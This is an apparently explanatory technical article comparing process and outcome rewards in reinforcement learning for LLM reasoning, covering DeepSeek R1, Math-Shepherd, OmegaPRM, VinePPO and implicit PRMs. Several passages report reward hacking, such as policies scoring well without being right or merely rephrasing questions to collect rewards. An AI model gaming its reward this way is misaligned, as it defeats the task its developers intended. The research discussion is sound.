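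Human examples did seem to hurt performance at first. To build R1, the version meant for general use, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. An early version scored only 59.0% on AIME 2024, a result they attribute to the small number of examples. Further training raised R1's score to 79.8%. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, however, R1-Zero still did better than the finished R1, scoring 88.1% against 78.8%.

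A second company, Moonshot AI, reported similar success in the same month. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on text and images, and reports that reinforcement learning with long chains of thought gave strong results without tree search, value functions or process reward models. It lists scores of 77.5 on AIME and 96.2 on MATH 500, and claims parity with o1. Together with R1-Zero, this is good evidence that a developer could reach the performance level of early 2025 without a PRM, though it can't show whether adding one would have helped.

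### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 but abandoned them. Guo and colleagues give three reasons in the R1 paper's section on failed attempts.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, but steps can be hard to define in general reasoning. Line breaks are enough to separate the steps in a tidy solution to a school problem. A long chain of thought, however, has false starts, and the policy may write a wrong line and then correct it. A PRM that penalises the wrong line could discourage exploration, while one that scores the line only after the correction is no longer judging a single step.

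It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct. Guo and colleagues say that labelling by models may not be accurate enough and that human labelling doesn't scale. The 20% error rate in PRM800K's labels supports this objection, though the figure comes from the same company. Cheaper labelling methods have appeared since, so the strength of the objection depends on how well they work.

Guo and colleagues' last reason is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking". The policy finds solutions that score well without being right, and the developer has to retrain the PRM, which takes more computing power and complicates training. They had good grounds to worry about learned rewards in general. When they used a reward model of human preferences to train R1 to be helpful, they found that long training could lead to hacking, so they used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700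 updates in the final stage.

But this last objection applies equally to ORMs. Guo and colleagues rejected learned reward models for reasoning tasks "whether outcome-based or process-based". They defend the answer checker, which happens to give outcome rewards. The objection wouldn't apply to a rule that could reliably check individual steps. Only the difficulty of defining a step is an objection to process rewards in particular.

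The paper reports no measurements for PRMs. It doesn't describe the PRM that DeepSeek tried, how the researchers labelled its training data, or how much it changed accuracy. Guo and colleagues say that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but that in their experiments the benefit during training was too small to justify the extra computation. Many people have cited this passage as proof that PRMs can't work, although Guo and colleagues say their failures don't prove that.

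### How much data outcome rewards need

Outcome rewards might still be a wasteful way to learn, even if they work in the end. The theorem of Jia and colleagues about inferring step rewards from whole-solution totals addresses this worry. They turn it into a method with four stages:

1. Split a set of solutions with known totals into two halves.
2. Use the first half to find the step rewards whose sums best match the totals.
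3. Fill in step rewards for the second half with the fitted function.
4. Give the second half to any algorithm that learns from step rewards on a fixed set of data.

The inferred rewards add an error of the same form as the one in the theorem. Learning from outcomes therefore requires no more solutions than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors" in their length. Finding the best-fitting rewards might still take a great deal of computation.

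The theorem assumes that the true step rewards add up to the total, and that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. An answer checker trivially satisfies the first condition by giving every step a reward of 0 except the last, which gets 1 if the answer is right. These rewards add up to the correct total for every solution but contain no information about where a mistake is. The theorem doesn't require that information because it guarantees a good estimate only of a policy's average total reward, not of the quality of each step, so it doesn't help find the wrong line in a proof.

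The data must also cover the steps that the new policy takes. If the old policy never found the key idea for a problem, no amount of its data will show that the idea works, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that uses it. The four-stage method requires even broader coverage, because its data must cover every policy that the learning algorithm might produce. Coverage is a severe difficulty for written reasoning. GRPO partly avoids it by sampling new solutions after each update, but the theorem then does not apply, because it assumes a fixed set of data from one policy.

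Jia and colleagues also have a result for developers who can run a checker on rollouts. They prove that the advantage of a step under any policy can serve as an ideal process reward, whereas rewarding the value after a step can lead to a worse policy. Developers could therefore use outcomes to compute step rewards as well as to replace them. Methods such as PRIME use this idea to learn step scores without step labels.

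### When the policy never succeeds

GRPO has a similar coverage requirement, because the policy learns nothing from a group of samples that all fail. In a group of 16, every sample will fail about 85% of the time if the policy solves the problem once in 100 attempts, and about 98% of the time if it solves it once in 1,000. R1-Zero started with a success rate of 15.6%, at which all 16 samples would fail only about 7% of the time. This figure treats all problems as equally difficult, and the hardest would have had far fewer successes.

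Liu, Dhole and colleagues encountered this problem with logic puzzles. In one of their two datasets, the policy had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of statements about other prices. In half of the puzzles, they removed a statement, which made the price impossible to work out and "Unknown" the right answer. They tested three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. Before training, accuracy on the solvable puzzles fell to nearly zero when the chain had more than six links. GRPO did not fix this, and training could collapse if failures dominated the early samples.

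The researchers' remedy, ANCHOR, adds a known correct solution to every group. If the policy's own seven samples all fail, the added solution is the one success in eight and gets an advantage of +2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. This made training stable and improved accuracy on both kinds of puzzle. But the added solution shows the policy every step of the reasoning, so ANCHOR brings back the worked examples that R1-Zero was supposed to make unnecessary. It therefore requires a way to produce those examples. Here a program could generate them because the researchers had built the puzzles themselves.

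DeepSeek had trouble with small models too. Its first attempts used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers got longer but became repetitive. Guo and colleagues saw large gains only with models of at least 32 billion parameters, and they advise others to use large models when testing this kind of training. Qwen2-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics, did improve later, which suggests that size isn't the only factor.

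Small models may also do better when trained on a large model's solutions than when trained with reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates. Another model of the same size scored 72.6% without reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning on solutions from R1, a larger model that had learned its reasoning through outcome rewards.

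There is some evidence that step rewards help the smallest policies. In a 2026 experiment, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. Process rewards alone brought it to 63.7% and outcome rewards alone to 53.8%. Process rewards also produced more valid steps. A lack of successes can hardly be the whole reason for the difference, since a policy that solves half its problems gets plenty of them. A mixture with only a tenth of the weight on process rewards did worse than outcome rewards alone, so adding a few step rewards doesn't always help. The experiment covers one very small model on easy problems, so it is weak evidence about training at DeepSeek's scale.

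### Problems without a reliable checker

The argument for outcome rewards is strongest in mathematics and programming contests, where a rule can determine whether the answer is right. Guo and colleagues found that a language model could also check answers against a reference answer, at least for answers of a phrase or a sentence. Essays and other long writing have no such reference answer, and Guo and colleagues call scaling up reinforcement learning on these tasks an open challenge. For R1, they relied on human-written data for such tasks and kept the reinforcement learning short.

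Checking an answer can be slow even when it is reliable. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing a change to a large program takes a long time. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. The gap was much larger on AIME 2024, a math competition, where R1 scored 79.8% and the chat model 39.2%.

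Reasoning that reaches the right answer can still be hard to read. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. R1 also had a safety reward from a model that judged the whole response, including the reasoning, while its helpfulness reward considered only the final summary. None of these rewards scored individual steps, but R1, unlike R1-Zero, can't fairly be described as rewarded only for its final answer.

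DeepSeek published its reward formulas, the sizes of the datasets used to train its learned reward models, and many of its training settings. Moonshot AI has said that Kimi k1.5 did not use a PRM. These disclosures cover two models from early 2025 and don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reward in their own training, so they can't establish that the leading developers have all settled on outcome rewards.

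## Labelling steps by sampling continuations

Human step labels are expensive, and DeepSeek gave that as one reason for dropping PRMs. An answer checker can replace the human labellers if a language model samples enough continuations from each step. If many of them reach the known answer, the steps so far are probably sound. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at DeepSeek, gave the best-known version of this method in *Math-Shepherd*. They took the idea from Monte Carlo Tree Search, in which a game-playing program judges a position partly by playing on from it.

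### Hard and soft labels

Wang and colleagues call the model that finishes the solutions the completer. After step $i$ it writes $N$ continuations, which end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. The soft label is the fraction of these that are right:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}.$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one of the answers is right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a policy writes a four-step solution with a mistake in the third step, and the completer writes 8 rollouts after each step.

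| Step | Is it correct? | Right rollouts out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | no | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One rollout from the third step corrected the mistake, which is enough to give that step a hard label of 1. The hard labels therefore place the first error one step too late, but the soft labels drop sharply at the right step.

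The PRM trains on either kind of label with the standard PRM loss, summed over the steps. If a step's label is 0.125, its term in the loss is smallest when the PRM's score is also 0.125, so a PRM trained on soft labels learns to estimate the completer's success rate. With hard labels, it learns to estimate the chance that at least one of $N$ rollouts succeeds, which is $1-(1-V)^N$ if the value after the step is $V$. For 8 rollouts, this chance is 0.66 when $V$ is 0.125, 0.98 when $V$ is 0.4, and almost exactly 1 when $V$ is 0.75. Hard labels therefore hide most of the difference between a promising partial solution and a mediocre one, and they make the PRM's scores depend on the number of rollouts per step.

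Wang and colleagues used hard labels anyway, because they could train the PRM with ordinary language-modelling code, using one reserved token for "has potential" and another for "no potential". They saw no substantial difference in the verifier's performance between hard and soft labels. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models and removed duplicates. LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, then generated 8 rollouts from each step. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

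### Math-Shepherd's results

The first test was choosing among 256 solutions to each problem. A solution's score was its lowest step score. The table shows the percentage of the 500 MATH test problems that each method got right.

| Policy | Majority voting | ORM | Math-Shepherd | Math-Shepherd with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
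| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

Math-Shepherd beat the ORM by 1.7 to 4.1 points here and by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K. But the PRM used more compute, because its labels took eight extra rollouts for every step. The ORM might have closed some of the gap if the same compute had gone into more solutions for it. A small reward model did worse than plain voting when it judged a large policy's solutions.

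Wang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, giving a reward after each step instead of only at the end of the solution. This raised Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with the ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%, and fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions reached 79.0% and 29.9%. The methods ranked in the same order on LLaMA2-7B. As in DeepSeekMath's experiment, the outcome reward came from a learned ORM, so these results don't show how step rewards compare with an answer checker, although the researchers had the answers needed to test this. The models also date from 2023, and DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero successfully without step rewards.

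### The arithmetic of label noise

Rollouts can also make a correct step look wrong. Suppose a step is right, but the rest of the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from there. All 8 rollouts then fail with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, in which case the step gets a hard label of 0.

Running more rollouts makes this mistake rarer, but it makes the opposite mistake more common. Compare a correct step and a wrong one that both leave the completer with a 10% chance of success:

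| Rollouts per step | Correct step gets label 0 | Wrong step gets label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 8 | 43% | 57% |
| 16 | 19% | 81% |
| 32 | 3% | 97% |

Each row adds up to 100% because the label depends only on the 10%. That figure is the same for both steps, so no number of rollouts can tell the two steps apart.

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared their labels with the automatic ones. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and 4 rollouts, 86% of the hard labels matched the human labels. Agreement fell as they added rollouts, which they attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as rollouts increased.

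Soft labels also have sampling noise. If the true value is 0.75, the standard deviation of a label from 8 rollouts is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 8} \approx 0.15$, so a fall from 6 successes to 5 between two steps is only weak evidence that the value fell. Halving the noise takes four times as many rollouts. Even with more rollouts, the soft labels of the two steps in the table would both converge to 0.1.

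The labels also got much worse when Wang and colleagues left the questions they were labelling out of the completer's training data, and they concluded that a completer should see the questions in advance. This should help the completer avoid failing after correct steps. But it may also make the completer more likely to recover from wrong steps, since a model that has partly memorised an answer can reach it from almost any step.

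*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 565,000 solutions to image problems, with hard labels from 16 rollouts per step. The labelling was lenient, and only 3.6% of the 3.17 million steps were labelled wrong. The researchers trained PRMs on different quarters of the data. Solutions that mixed right and wrong labels worked better than the solutions with the lowest success rates, although the two subsets had similar shares of wrong labels (11.0% and 12.6%). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that were labelled right when only a few of the 16 rollouts succeeded, and they think most of these steps are actually wrong. When they used a selection rule that avoids such steps, training on a tenth of the data matched training on the full set.

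### OmegaPRM and the search for the first error

The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. Sampling eight rollouts after each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts, as Ding, Shi and colleagues point out in *SCAN* (2025). Software agents can require far more computation, because a program may have to rebuild the agent's environment before every rollout. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) estimates 6,000 GPU-hours for valuing every action in just 30 runs of an agent that repairs computer networks.

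Lightman and colleagues had labelled solutions only up to the first mistake. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, therefore looked for that mistake directly, by binary search. Their method is called OmegaPRM. Say a 16-step solution goes wrong at step 11:

1. Some rollouts from the end of step 8 succeed, so the error is in steps 9 to 16.
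2. No rollout from the end of step 12 succeeds, so it is in steps 9 to 12.
3. Some rollouts from the end of step 10 succeed, which leaves steps 11 and 12.
4. No rollout from the end of step 11 succeeds, so step 11 is the first error.

With 8 rollouts at each point, this takes 32 rollouts instead of 128. For $M$ steps and $k$ rollouts at each point, the total number of rollouts grows with $k \log M$ rather than $kM$.

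The search assumes that correct steps always have a successful rollout and wrong ones never do. One wrong label can permanently send it into the wrong half of the steps. If all 8 rollouts from the end of step 8 failed by chance, the search would move to steps 1 to 8 and mark a correct step as the error. Labelling every step would at least reveal successes after steps 9 and 10, suggesting that a label was wrong.

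Luo and colleagues tried to limit this by first running 32 rollouts on each question and dropping questions with no right answers or no wrong ones. The filter is rather loose, since it keeps a question with a single success in 32. If a correct step leaves the chance of success at 1 in 32, all 8 rollouts from that step will fail 78% of the time.

OmegaPRM also reuses its rollouts. The program keeps every partial solution it has tested as a node in a tree, together with the rollouts from that point. A rollout with a wrong answer is itself a solution with an error in it, so the program can search it too, without starting again from the question. To choose the next rollout $r$ from a node $s$, it computes

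$$Q(s,r) = 0.5^{\,1-\text{MC}(s)} \times 0.9^{\,\text{length}(r)/500},$$

where $\text{MC}(s)$ is the fraction of the node's rollouts that succeeded and the length is in tokens. A wrong rollout of 500 tokens scores 0.76 if the success rate at its node is 0.75, but 0.49 if it is 0.125. The program thus prefers mistakes that the policy would usually have avoided, much as OpenAI preferred convincing wrong answers. It adds a bonus for nodes it has seldom visited, and stops after 100 searches per question.

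A "step" here is any run of tokens about a sixteenth as long as an average solution, regardless of line breaks. Luo and colleagues suspected that PRM training doesn't need steps that make sense as units. If they are right, that would partly answer DeepSeek's complaint that steps are hard to define.

With the same computing budget, labelling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, of which the researchers used 1.5 million. Luo and colleagues don't break down this 75-fold difference, but binary search alone needs about a quarter as many rollouts as labelling every step of a 16-step solution, so most of the difference must come from something else, presumably the tree.

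"Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision" reports that OmegaPRM raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from voting over 64 solutions, which needs no reward model.

| Method | Gemini Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 51 | 42.3 |
| Majority voting | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| Voting weighted by a PRM with a rollout label on every step | 67.2 | 55.2 |
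| Voting weighted by a PRM trained on PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Voting weighted by OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 58.2 |

The PRM itself added 2.2 points for Gemini Pro, or eleven problems, and 3.5 points for Gemma. It also did better than the PRM trained on human labels, as Wang and colleagues had reported for Math-Shepherd on MATH. However, the human labels in PRM800K are for GPT-4's solutions, so these comparisons don't show that rollout labels are more accurate. They may only show that it helps to train on more solutions, and on ones similar to those the PRM will score.

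Luo and colleagues preferred soft labels, which gave 70.1% accuracy in classifying steps, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) reports a similar result for image problems, using 747,000 labels made with OmegaPRM's method. Choosing among 16 solutions by average step score gave 43.0% accuracy with soft labels and 34.4% with hard labels, the latter barely above the policy's 33.9% without selection. Choosing by minimum step score narrowed the gap, with soft labels at 37.4% and hard labels at 36.8%. Ding and colleagues found that soft labels on every step were also noisy, and got their best results by using them only near the apparent first error.

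### Whose chance of success?

A rollout label depends on the completer as well as the step. If a better completer recovered from the wrong third step in four rollouts out of eight, the soft label would rise from 0.125 to 0.5, even though the step is still wrong. Improving the completer therefore doesn't reliably improve the labels. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels from PRM800K. The two agreed only 61% to 67% of the time, and labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels slightly less often than those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

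Xie and colleagues had another language model read the successful rollouts and count a rollout as a failure if it reached the answer by explicitly revising the step in question. In the best case, this raised agreement from 61% to 71%. It doesn't help with correct steps whose rollouts fail, because a later failure isn't evidence for or against the earlier step.

Ding and colleagues adjust for the completer's strength by dividing each soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole question and capping the result at 1. If that rate is 0.75, the four labels in the first example become 1, 1, 0.17 and 0, which is much closer to a judgement of correctness. But a step with no successful rollouts still gets 0, so the method can't fix the label of the correct step on the hard problem. They avoid most such cases by labelling only solutions to questions that the completer usually gets right,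 so the PRM is trained on few hard problems.

A reward model can also estimate both correctness and the chance of success. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) trained a model with one output for correctness, using labels from DeepSeek-V3, and another for the chance of success. They ranked solutions by a weighted sum of the two. With 512 solutions per MATH problem from a 7-billion-parameter policy, they picked a right answer 63.4% of the time, compared with 58.4% using a model of correctness alone and 60.4% using Math-Shepherd's method. They also found that a correctness model was better at detecting early errors and a value model was better at detecting late ones. Perhaps this is because a completer has little room to recover near the end of a solution, so a wrong step there more often coincides with a low chance of success.

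For guiding a search or training a policy, the chance of success may be more useful, but it must be measured for the policy in use. Math-Shepherd's labels measured LLemma-7B's ability to finish a solution, whichever policy the PRM was judging. Before PPO, Mistral-7B scored 37.3% on MATH when the PRM chose its answers and 35.1% with majority voting. After PPO, it scored 41.1% with the PRM and 42.3% with voting. Wang and colleagues thought the old reward model was no longer good enough for the improved policy. The ORM also fell behind voting, even though its labels didn't depend on a completer, so a change in the policy's solutions was probably part of the cause. On GSM8K, the PRM stayed a point ahead of voting. Wang and colleagues left alternating repeatedly between labelling and training to future work.

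## Rewards for progress, and step scores learned without step labels

Rollout labels can be high after a wrong step, which is a defect if step rewards are meant to measure correctness. Setlur and colleagues instead want step rewards to divide the credit for reaching the right answer among the steps. This keeps the outcome as the measure of success but still rewards every step. The difficulty is finding step rewards that don't change the goal.

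### Rewarding the change in value

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives a number to every situation. A move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ then earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, but with written solutions researchers usually set it to 1. Over $k$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

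$$(\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \dots + (\Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}) = \Phi_k - \Phi_0.$$

The terms in the middle cancel, as they do with advantages. If the potential is the value, the total is the outcome minus the starting value. The starting value is the same for every solution to a problem, so a policy that maximises the total also maximises the outcome.

The four steps of the solution in the rollout-label example have values of 0.75, 0.75, 0.125 and 0, and we assume the policy's chance of reaching a correct answer before the first step was also 0.75.

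| Step | Is it correct? | Value after the step | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| 4 | no | 0 | −0.125 |

The changes add up to −0.75, and the third step gets five-sixths of that. The fourth step gets the rest because it eliminated the policy's remaining chance of recovering. GRPO would have given all four steps the same penalty.

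Rewarding the value itself would change the goal. A policy could restate the question ten times and collect 0.75 each time without getting closer to an answer, whereas rewarding the change in value would give it 0 for each restatement. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a policy with the values of a strong second policy, it learned only to rephrase the question. Ng and colleagues proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any extra reward not based on a potential may favor a policy that is worse at the original task.

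The potential doesn't have to be accurate. Its errors at intermediate steps cancel when the step rewards are added up, as long as the answer checker scores the finished solution. If a learned model scores the finished solution too, its error in that final score stays in the total.

Rewarding the change in value at each step speeds up learning. With an outcome reward, the update for a step depends on whether that one solution ended well, which may have had little to do with the step. The change in value gives the same update on average, with less noise. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several standard learning algorithms, adding rewards for changes in a potential has the same effect as using the potential for the initial value estimates, so a good potential gives learning a better starting point.

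### Measuring progress with a prover

Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a second policy, the prover $\mu$, instead of the base policy $\pi$ that they are training. Each step gets the reward

$$V^{\pi}_t + \alpha\,(V^{\mu}_t - V^{\mu}_{t-1}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. They call a model that predicts the prover's progress a process advantage verifier (PAV).

Rewarding progress measured under the base policy itself would add almost nothing. The value before a step doesn't depend on which step the policy writes next, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. With $\mu = \pi$, the reward is therefore equivalent to $(1+\alpha)V^{\pi}_t$, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. A weak base policy also has values near 0 before and after almost every step, so there is almost no progress to measure.

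A very strong prover is no better, because it succeeds whatever the base policy has written. Suppose the base policy succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% after a bad one. Letting it write $K$ solutions and counting a success if any is right gives a stronger prover, whose value is $1-(1-V)^K$ instead of $V$. A PRM learns this same quantity from hard labels with $K$ rollouts.

| K | Value after the good step | Value after the bad step | Difference |
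|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A good prover separates the steps that the base policy might take, and doesn't rank them too differently from the base policy. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for an idealised update with exact values, the guaranteed improvement grows as the prover separates the steps more, and shrinks when it ranks them very differently from the base policy. A prover can meet both conditions and still be weaker than the base policy.

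The second condition matters because the method gives up part of the guarantee from 1999. Under full shaping, a step would also get credit for every later change in the prover's value. Those changes would cancel, and the average update would point the same way as with outcome rewards alone. Setlur and colleagues count only the immediate change, so a prover can alter what the base policy learns, for better or worse. For the same reason, it isn't enough to know that any policy's advantage can be an ideal process reward, as Jia and colleagues proved, because their proof doesn't show which policy's advantage teaches fastest.

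The experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. Beam search guided by a PAV was 8% to 10% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an ORM. It also used 1.5 to 5 times less compute according to the paper's abstract, but 10 times less for the two smaller models and 5 times less for the largest according to its results section. A prover with $K = 4$ did better than one with $K = 2$ or $K = 32$. The 9-billion model was a better prover for the 27-billion model than the 27-billion model was for itself.

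Part of that gain comes from searching step by step instead of ranking finished solutions. When Setlur and colleagues used the PAV only to rank finished solutions from the 9-billion-parameter model, its lead over the ORM fell to about 4%. Beam search with only the base policy's values needed about eight times as much compute as beam search with the PAV, so the prover also seems to help.

In reinforcement learning, the PAV raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone for both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, and used about a sixth of the samples. The baseline is called "ORM-RL", but its formula uses the answer checker's verdict. If the baseline was trained that way, this experiment makes the comparison with a checker that Math-Shepherd and DeepSeekMath lacked. The 2-billion model was the best prover for both policies, even though both overtook it within a few updates.

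### VinePPO

Any method based on changes in value needs good value estimates. PPO gets its estimates from a second model, the critic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested the critic's predictions against nearly exact values, computed by running 256 rollouts from each step. The paper also sampled five possible next steps and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest score. For most of training, the critic did so hardly more often than chance.

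Ordinary diagnostics hadn't revealed the problem, because the critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which normally indicates good training. Its errors grew toward the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones vary more.

VinePPO replaces the critic with rollouts. After each step, the current policy writes $K$ rollouts, nine by default, and the fraction that succeed is the value estimate. Every token of a step gets the change in this estimate as its advantage. The policy learns only from the original solutions. VinePPO estimates values in the same way that rollout labels are made, except that the policy being trained writes the completions, so the estimates are always up to date.

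Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods, by a wider margin on MATH. Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update for the small model and twice as long for the large one, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the small model and about two-thirds for the large one. When the methods had fitted the training problems equally well, VinePPO was also the most accurate on test problems.

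The comparison with GRPO is less clear. All the methods learned from 64 solutions per question, but that count leaves out VinePPO's extra rollouts, and GRPO could have used the compute for those rollouts on larger groups. The solutions were also short by current standards. Rollouts after every step of a chain of thought as long as R1's would take far more compute.

### Reading step scores from an outcome model

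Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid rollouts altogether. They start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and train the other, $\pi_\theta$. The reward of a whole solution $y$ is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

with $\beta$ set to 0.05 in their experiments. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more likely. The function $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ turns it into a probability, and training can then use the ordinary ORM loss with the answer checker's verdicts as labels.

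A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each step:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}, \qquad q_t = r_1 + \dots + r_t.$$

Yuan and colleagues use $r_t$ as the step's reward and call the result an implicit PRM. Here is an invented example:

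| Step | Trained probability ÷ reference probability | Step reward | Partial sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | +0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.115 | −0.095 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.035 | −0.130 |

The partial sum $q_t$ behaves like a value. For a partial solution $p$ and a continuation $z$, the definition gives

$$e^{r/\beta} = \frac{\pi_\theta(p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid p)}.$$

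Now average over continuations sampled from the reference model. Each one has the weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid p)$, which cancels the last denominator, and the remaining probabilities $\pi_\theta(z \mid p)$ add up to 1. Only the first fraction is left. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t\right].$$

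So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the rewards that the reference model's continuations would get. It lies between their mean, which corresponds to soft rollout labels, and their maximum, which corresponds to hard ones. A smaller $\beta$ moves it toward the maximum.

The equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it shows that the step scores agree with the model's own rewards for finished solutions, but not that those rewards are accurate. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises a related objection, that training fits only the sum for the whole solution, while users of the model score partial solutions.

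The scores also can't be compared between problems. Before the first step, $q_0$ is 0, so the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's solutions is 1 for every problem. If the reference model solves a problem 90% of the time and all its correct solutions get the same reward, that reward can be at most $0.05 \times \ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.005$. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the limit is 0.23.

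Yuan and colleagues trained the models on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and tested them by using them to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three policies. The table shows average accuracy on MATH.

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, trained on pairs of a right and a wrong solution | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, trained with the ORM loss | 48.4 |
| Math-Shepherd's method on the same data | 47.8 |
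| The reference model's own probabilities, with no reward training | 45.8 |
| AutoPSV's method on the same data | 45.7 |

Math-Shepherd needed about 38.8 times as much compute as the implicit PRM with the ORM loss. Yuan and colleagues' abstract describes this as a saving in training data, but their experiments measured compute. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit PRM didn't help, though the researchers warn that the reason might be noise in the labels or the way they used them.

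The fourth row of the table is a reason for caution, because a general-purpose chat model that had never seen the outcome labels came within two points of Math-Shepherd's method just by scoring how likely each solution was. The experiment also has no ordinary ORM trained on the same data, so it can't show how much the log-ratio form contributes. Training made the model a worse policy, lowering its own accuracy on MATH from 45.2% to 25.8% with the pairs and to 28.6% with the ORM loss.

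Other methods also get step scores from outcomes. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on outcomes, labels a step as an error if the verifier's confidence drops far enough, and then trains on those labels as well. *FreePRM* (2025) starts by labelling every step of a right solution correct and every step of a wrong solution incorrect. This would mislabel the first two steps in the four-step example. To absorb some of this noise, the method gives the PRM an extra output for uncertain steps.

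### PRIME

Updating a PRM during training would help keep it reliable as the policy changes, but *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) puts the cost of estimating new step labels at about ten times as many rollouts as sampling only whole solutions. An implicit PRM needs only outcome labels, which reinforcement learning with an answer checker produces anyway. Cui and colleagues built PRIME on this fact. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the loop, which runs roughly as follows:

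1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and the checker marks them.
2. The program filters the problems by how many of the solutions were right.
3. It updates the implicit PRM on the checker's verdicts.
4. The PRM scores the solutions token by token.
5. The program combines these scores with the outcome rewards, compares each solution with the average of the others for the same problem, and updates the policy.

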